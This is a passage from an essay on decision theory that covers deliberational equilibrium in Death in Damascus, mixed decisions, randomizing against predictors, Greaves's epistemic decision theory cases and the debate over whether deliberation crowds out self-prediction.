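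new p = (kp + a)/(k + a + d),

where a and d are the amounts by which Aleppo and Damascus exceed the status quo, or zero if they don't. The number k determines how cautiously the agent adjusts. With k = 10, the man's deliberation runs as follows:

| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 4.58 | 4.42 |
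| 3 | 0.447 | 4.53 | 4.47 |

The credence approaches 0.45, where neither act is better than the status quo and the rule leaves the credence unchanged. With k = 1, the man overreacts: his credence goes from 0.2 to 0.84, then to 0.11 and 0.87, and eventually alternates between about 0.10 and 0.88. As with repeated prediction, the equilibrium exists in both cases, but only the cautious agent reaches it.

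Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, adds that this kind of deliberation always converges in Death in Damascus if the credences change continuously. If they change in steps, they may oscillate, but they are still certain to converge under plausible conditions, such as when the adjustments shrink over time.

### What an equilibrium permits

An agent who reaches 0.45 must still choose where to go. Arntzenius and James Joyce both use Skyrms's dynamics, but they disagree about what the agent has learned by reaching equilibrium.

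Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should never foresee regretting a decision. He illustrates this with a case from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values pressing it at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it at 0. Johnny initially gives himself a 1 percent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he thinks that anyone who would press the button is 90 percent likely to be one, and that he certainly isn't one if he doesn't press. Once he is sure he will press, pressing is worth −89.

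Arntzenius's solution is to count Johnny as rational if his credences are in equilibrium when he finishes deliberating. The two acts are equally good when his credence in being a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 0.10, that he will press. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing is still worth 1, so Johnny would have a reason to keep adjusting.)

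Arntzenius calls the result a mixed decision. Johnny ends his deliberation with a credence of 0.10 that he will press, whereas in a mixed strategy he would decide to press with that probability. Whether he then presses is outside the scope of decision theory. Arntzenius admits that a decision theory that evaluates credences rather than acts is "odd, to say the least". He prefers it because people hardly ever have a suitable chance device, and because adding one would give them a different decision with infinitely many more options.

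Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium exists by applying Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to the rule that updates the agent's credences. This requires a continuous rule and finitely many acts and situations. An agent may have several equilibria, so he adds that an ideally rational person is always in one with the highest utility. As with repeated prediction, neither consistency nor the dynamics guarantees that the agent will be in such an equilibrium.

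Joyce's *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) keeps the usual view that decision theory evaluates acts. On his view, an agent should act on an evaluation only if that evaluation reflects all the relevant evidence freely available, including evidence from the deliberation itself. The man shouldn't leave for Aleppo just because it looked better at p = 0.2, since he could easily have worked out what his leaning implied. At equilibrium he has used that evidence and the two acts are tied, so he may pick either one arbitrarily.

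Armendt defends an even simpler view, using another of Egan's cases. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She expects to hit, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan objects that causal decision theory endorses shooting even though shooting seems irrational.

Armendt replies that causal decision theory endorses shooting only given Mary's initial beliefs. Once she notices that she is inclined to shoot, she has evidence of the lesion, and the theory endorses holding back. On this view, Egan has combined advice based on her earlier beliefs with an intuition based on her later ones. This seems a good answer to the charge that the theory tells Mary to do what she expects to turn out badly, but it leaves open when she should stop deliberating, which Joyce's requirement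 is meant to settle.

### Why reaching equilibrium may not be enough

If the man picks Aleppo at equilibrium and then notices his choice, his credence that he will go there rises to 1. Aleppo is then worth −1 and Damascus 10, so he wants to turn back. Arntzenius's agent avoids regret only as long as he doesn't learn what he is doing. Joyce can accept the regret, because it depends on evidence the man didn't have until he picked. But a journey to Aleppo takes time, and the man can reconsider at every stop along the road. It is hard to see why his first pick should bind him if he can still act on what he learned from it.

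The value of 4.5 is also misleading as a forecast. It comes from treating the man's city and Death's as independent, but he believes they almost always match. At p = 0.45, he thinks he has a 45 percent chance of dying in Aleppo after paying for the trip and a 55 percent chance of dying at home, so his expected payoff is −0.45. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on miscalculating expected utility. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which leads to a similar process of deliberation.

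Tossing a real coin would help the man, as William Harper suggested in 1986, since Death might predict that he will toss it but not how it will land. With a fair coin, he has an even chance of survival wherever Death goes, and he pays for the trip half the time, so his expected payoff is 4.5. This time the figure is a genuine forecast, because the result of the toss is independent of the entry in the book.

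But he shouldn't set the coin's probability equal to the equilibrium credence. Suppose he can choose the probability c of going to Aleppo, and Death foresees c but not the outcome. If Death always waits in the more likely city, setting c to 0.45 sends Death to Damascus and gives an expected payoff of 4.05, which is less than the fair coin gives. If Death instead goes to Aleppo with the same probability c, using a separate coin, the expected payoff is 19c − 20c². Its maximum is 4.5125, at c = 0.475.

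That setting isn't a deliberational equilibrium. At p = 0.475, Damascus is worth 4.75 and Aleppo 4.25, so the man would want to lower p. In performative prediction terms, 0.475 is optimal but not stable. The dynamics don't settle there because causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed while comparing the acts, much as a stop-gradient holds the outcome fixed during training. The man can benefit from the better setting only if he can commit to it.

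The coin also doesn't help against some predictors. If Death can foresee how the coin will land, the man dies anyway, and tossing a fair coin is worth −0.5, less than staying at home. Paul Weirich described a Death who punishes randomizing by breaking his other appointments and finding the man wherever he is. Armendt considers such cases fanciful but is wary of solving a problem by adding an option it didn't include. If the man can choose only Damascus or Aleppo, advising him to toss a coin addresses a different problem.

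Punishing uncertainty can even remove the equilibrium. Suppose Death always comes to the city the man chooses when his final credence that he will go to Aleppo is strictly between 0 and 1. He then dies wherever he goes, so staying in Damascus is better by the cost of the trip, and his credence in Aleppo falls. But when it reaches 0, Death waits in Damascus and Aleppo becomes better, so no credence is in equilibrium.

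Arntzenius recognizes that his proof fails for predictors like this, because their behavior jumps when the agent becomes certain. He replies that such predictors are physically impossible if the laws of nature are continuous. If Death instead became gradually more likely to punish the man as the man's credence rose from 0, the proof would hold, and there would be an equilibrium near 0 where the chance of punishment was about 90 percent. The man's prospects would still be hardly better than if he had stayed.

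*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* examines one of several related ideas called the sure thing principle. Let E be something that the agent's choice doesn't affect. If acts A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B exactly when A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true. This principle seems hard to deny, and ordinary causal decision theory satisfies it. The article shows that the principle leads to instability under minimal assumptions, so a theory that always gave stable advice would have to reject either the principle or one of those assumptions.

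### Beliefs that affect their own truth

In Death in Damascus, the agent wants to survive, and accurate beliefs are only a means to that end. Hilary Greaves asks in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) what someone should believe if accuracy is the only goal and the belief itself affects what is true. Two of her cases have the simplest possible response maps:

- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x.
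- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how she feels. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

As with the earlier agents that had these maps, every credence matches the resulting chance in Leap, but only 1/2 does in Promotion. If Alice knows how her boss thinks, she can tell that any other credence is wrong.

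Under a theory that requires only that credence match chance, Bob may therefore have any credence that he will succeed, while Alice must have a credence of 1/2. Under a theory that requires maximizing expected accuracy, Bob should instead be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fall, since either belief makes itself true. Accuracy gives him no reason to prefer success. Bob also wants to live, but that is a practical reason for confidence, not evidence that he will succeed.

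Alice's expected penalty under the quadratic score is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²,

which is lowest at 1/2. Matching the chance and maximizing accuracy therefore agree in her case.

In a simpler theory, people ignore a belief's influence on the outcome and rate each possible credence by its expected accuracy according to their present credences. Since the quadratic score is strictly proper, their present credence always has the highest expected accuracy. This seems reasonable for Bob, but it would also let Alice remain 90 percent confident while knowing that her confidence gives her a 10 percent chance. Ruling this out takes a separate requirement that credences match known chances.

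Causal and evidential versions of the accuracy theory agree about Bob and Alice, because Bob's and Alice's beliefs cause the chances. They disagree when a belief is only evidence of something that has already happened. In another of Greaves's cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. If the colleague predicted that she would believe this, he has probably scrambled some files that she relies on for many other beliefs. The evidential version recommends believing that he is innocent, because this would be a sign that the files are sound. The causal version recommends believing that he is guilty, because her belief can't affect whether the files were scrambled.

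Even the causal version can recommend ignoring the evidence. Emily sees a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives a total penalty of 10 × 1/4, or 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then wrong about one child and right about ten, for a penalty of 1.

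| Standard | Bob's success | Alice's promotion | The child in front of Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the chance or the evidence | Any credence | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximize accuracy, counting influence | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Maximize accuracy by present credences, ignoring influence | Present credence | Present credence | Present credence |

Greaves concludes that one form of causal epistemic decision theory handles most of her cases well, but that no theory of this type gives the intuitively right answer in cases like Emily's. She takes this as evidence that epistemic rationality, as we ordinarily understand it, isn't a matter of bringing about accurate beliefs.

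Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the idea that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good. They judge the act of adopting a belief by whether it improves the world, and the state of having that belief by whether it fits the world as it is. To evaluate Emily's belief, we should therefore hold the facts fixed. A child is in front of her, so she should believe that. This gets her case right, and it resembles the objectives that lead forecasters to fixed points by holding the outcome constant. But in Bob's case, fitting the facts may not determine a unique belief, because any credence he adopts will fit the chance it creates.

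In some cases, no matching belief exists. In 2013, Michael Caie discussed a proposition that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, which is the threshold agent's rule. If we score the agent on the proposition and its negation, the most accurate credences are 1/2 in the proposition and 1 in its negation. The proposition is then false, and the total penalty is 0.25. Credences that obey the laws of probability must add up to 1, and their lowest possible penalty is 0.5, so an agent who cares only about accuracy has to break those laws.

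### Can an agent predict a choice while making it?

Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce assume that the man in Damascus has a credence about where he will go while he is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a deliberating agent can have such credences. Philosophers call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002).

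The first is about betting. On a common view, your credence in an event is the highest fraction of a prize you would pay for a ticket that wins the prize if the event happens. But suppose you are choosing between acts worth 10 and 8, and someone offers you a ticket that pays out if you choose the worse one. If the ticket costs 1 and pays 4, or costs 97 and pays 100, you can buy it, choose the worse act and end up with 11. If it costs 0.01 and pays 0.04, you should refuse, although the odds are the same as for the ticket that costs 1. Your decision depends on the net gain, and we can't infer from it how likely you thought either act was.

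The argument shows that a bet can't measure a credence about one's present options, but it doesn't show that no such credence exists. A large bet on whether you will be asleep by midnight may keep you awake, but you can still have an opinion about how likely sleep was before anyone offered the bet. Only someone who thinks a credence is nothing more than a disposition to bet has to conclude that there is no credence about one's present options.

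Spohn and Levi also argue that credences about one's own choice would be useless, because an agent compares acts by what would follow from each, not by how likely each is. Such credences are useless to Mary in Newcomb's problem, since taking both boxes is better by $1 whatever she expects to do. In Death in Damascus, however, the man needs a credence about Death's location, and his expectations about his own choice bear on it.

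In fact, he can hardly avoid having a credence about his choice if he follows causal decision theory. Suppose he thinks Death's book is right 90 percent of the time and gives a credence of 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo. By the laws of probability,

0.45 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

so p must be 0.4375. Anyone who rejects credences about present options therefore has to reject at least one of the other numbers as well. Evidential decision theory needs only the 90 percent, since it evaluates each act on the assumption that the man performs it. The thesis thus threatens ordinary causal decision theory in these cases, and not only the dynamics that Skyrms added to it.

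Levi also argues from what makes an act an option. If the man is certain that he will choose rationally and knows which act is rational, he is also certain that he won't choose the other. On Levi's view, an act he is certain he won't perform isn't an option for him. Only the rational act is left, so he has no choice for a theory to guide. This argument is stronger against certainty than against a credence of 0.45, which leaves both cities open.

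Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Levi writes in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that Rabinowicz also thinks the thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction would matter less for the theory of rational choice and for game theory than its supporters suppose, even if it were true. Levi disagrees on both points.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) responds to a larger group of arguments and adds an objection to the thesis's consequences. If the thesis were true, people would lose their credences about an act whenever they began to deliberate about it and regain them when they finished. The standard rule for learning from evidence covers how to revise a credence, but not how to acquire one where there was none. The usual definition of conditional probability would also fail. It defines the probability that Death is in Aleppo,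 given that the man goes there, as the probability of both divided by the probability that he goes, and this ratio is undefined if the man has no credence about going.

Defenders of the thesis can avoid this last problem by treating conditional credences as basic, but they still have to explain why an agent should disregard evidence about himself while deciding. The man may know that he has fled from danger every time he has faced it. It would be strange if he had to ignore this because he was now deciding whether to flee.

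One answer is that a decision rests on your reasons for acting, not on evidence that you will act. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict that you will go for a walk without having decided to, even though predictions and decisions both leave you with a view of your future. On this account, a man who asks how likely he is to flee has stopped asking whether to flee. That may be why predicting your own choice while deliberating feels like an evasion, though someone can presumably ask both questions within the same minute.

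Joyce grants deliberating agents a similar freedom but lets them keep credences about their own choices. He argues that someone who regards a choice as free doesn't have to match their belief about it to earlier evidence, because the decision will make the belief true. Bob's case is similar.

Much of the dispute may be about words. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) that the thesis holds if credences are dispositions to bet, as Frank Ramsey modeled them, but fails under a trivial extension of his model. They find that Joyce largely agrees with the tradition he criticizes once he and his opponents use "intention", "prediction" and "belief" in the same way. Katia Vavova thinks Hájek refutes many bad arguments for the thesis but overlooks its most plausible version and the real puzzle behind it, which is how agents should take account of evidence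 about what they are likely to do.

The case for the thesis seems weak if it means that such credences are impossible, but it is stronger if it means only that they shouldn't settle what to do. The equilibrium theorists mostly don't use them that way. The man's credence of 0.45, for example, affects his choice only as evidence about Death.

### Which fixed-point arguments survive the challenge

If Spohn and Levi are right, Skyrms's dynamics would have nothing to describe, since they model how an agent's credences about its present options change during deliberation. Arntzenius's theory would also fail, because it takes a rational decision to consist of such credences. Joyce's requirement to use all the available evidence would remain, but the man's leaning toward Aleppo could no longer give him evidence through a credence that he will go there.

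An outside observer's fixed points are unaffected, because the observer isn't deliberating about the man's choice. The observer can ask which forecast would be correct if the man read it, and Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem would still give the answer. However, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the related claim that even an observer with full information about a free agent and their situation may sometimes be unable to predict what the agent will choose, even when the choice isn't random.

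An agent can also randomize without having credences about his own choice. A man who sets a device to send him to Aleppo with probability 0.475 is choosing among settings. He knows the chance of each result because he knows the device, and he needs no credence about which setting he will choose. Equilibrium in games does not require such credences either if we read a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, since each player then has credences only about the others.

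Greaves's cases are also mostly unaffected by the dispute over credences about present options. Bob's credence is about whether he will clear the chasm, not whether he will jump, and Alice's is about what her boss will do. Neither is about a present option, so the argument that only 1/2 is consistent for Alice doesn't depend on the dispute's outcome.

The driver who passes identical exits is harder to classify. The driver's credence about the other exits concerns past or future choices, which the thesis allows. But each of those choices is the same decision made in the same state of mind, and if the driver treats settling this one as settling them all, a credence about the others is very nearly a credence about the present choice. Levi's supporters could replace that credence with a choice among policies, each of which fixes a probability of continuing at every exit. This is enough to calculate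 that 20/27 is the best policy, but they would lose the further argument that the driver, having predicted 20/27, has no reason to depart from it at this exit.
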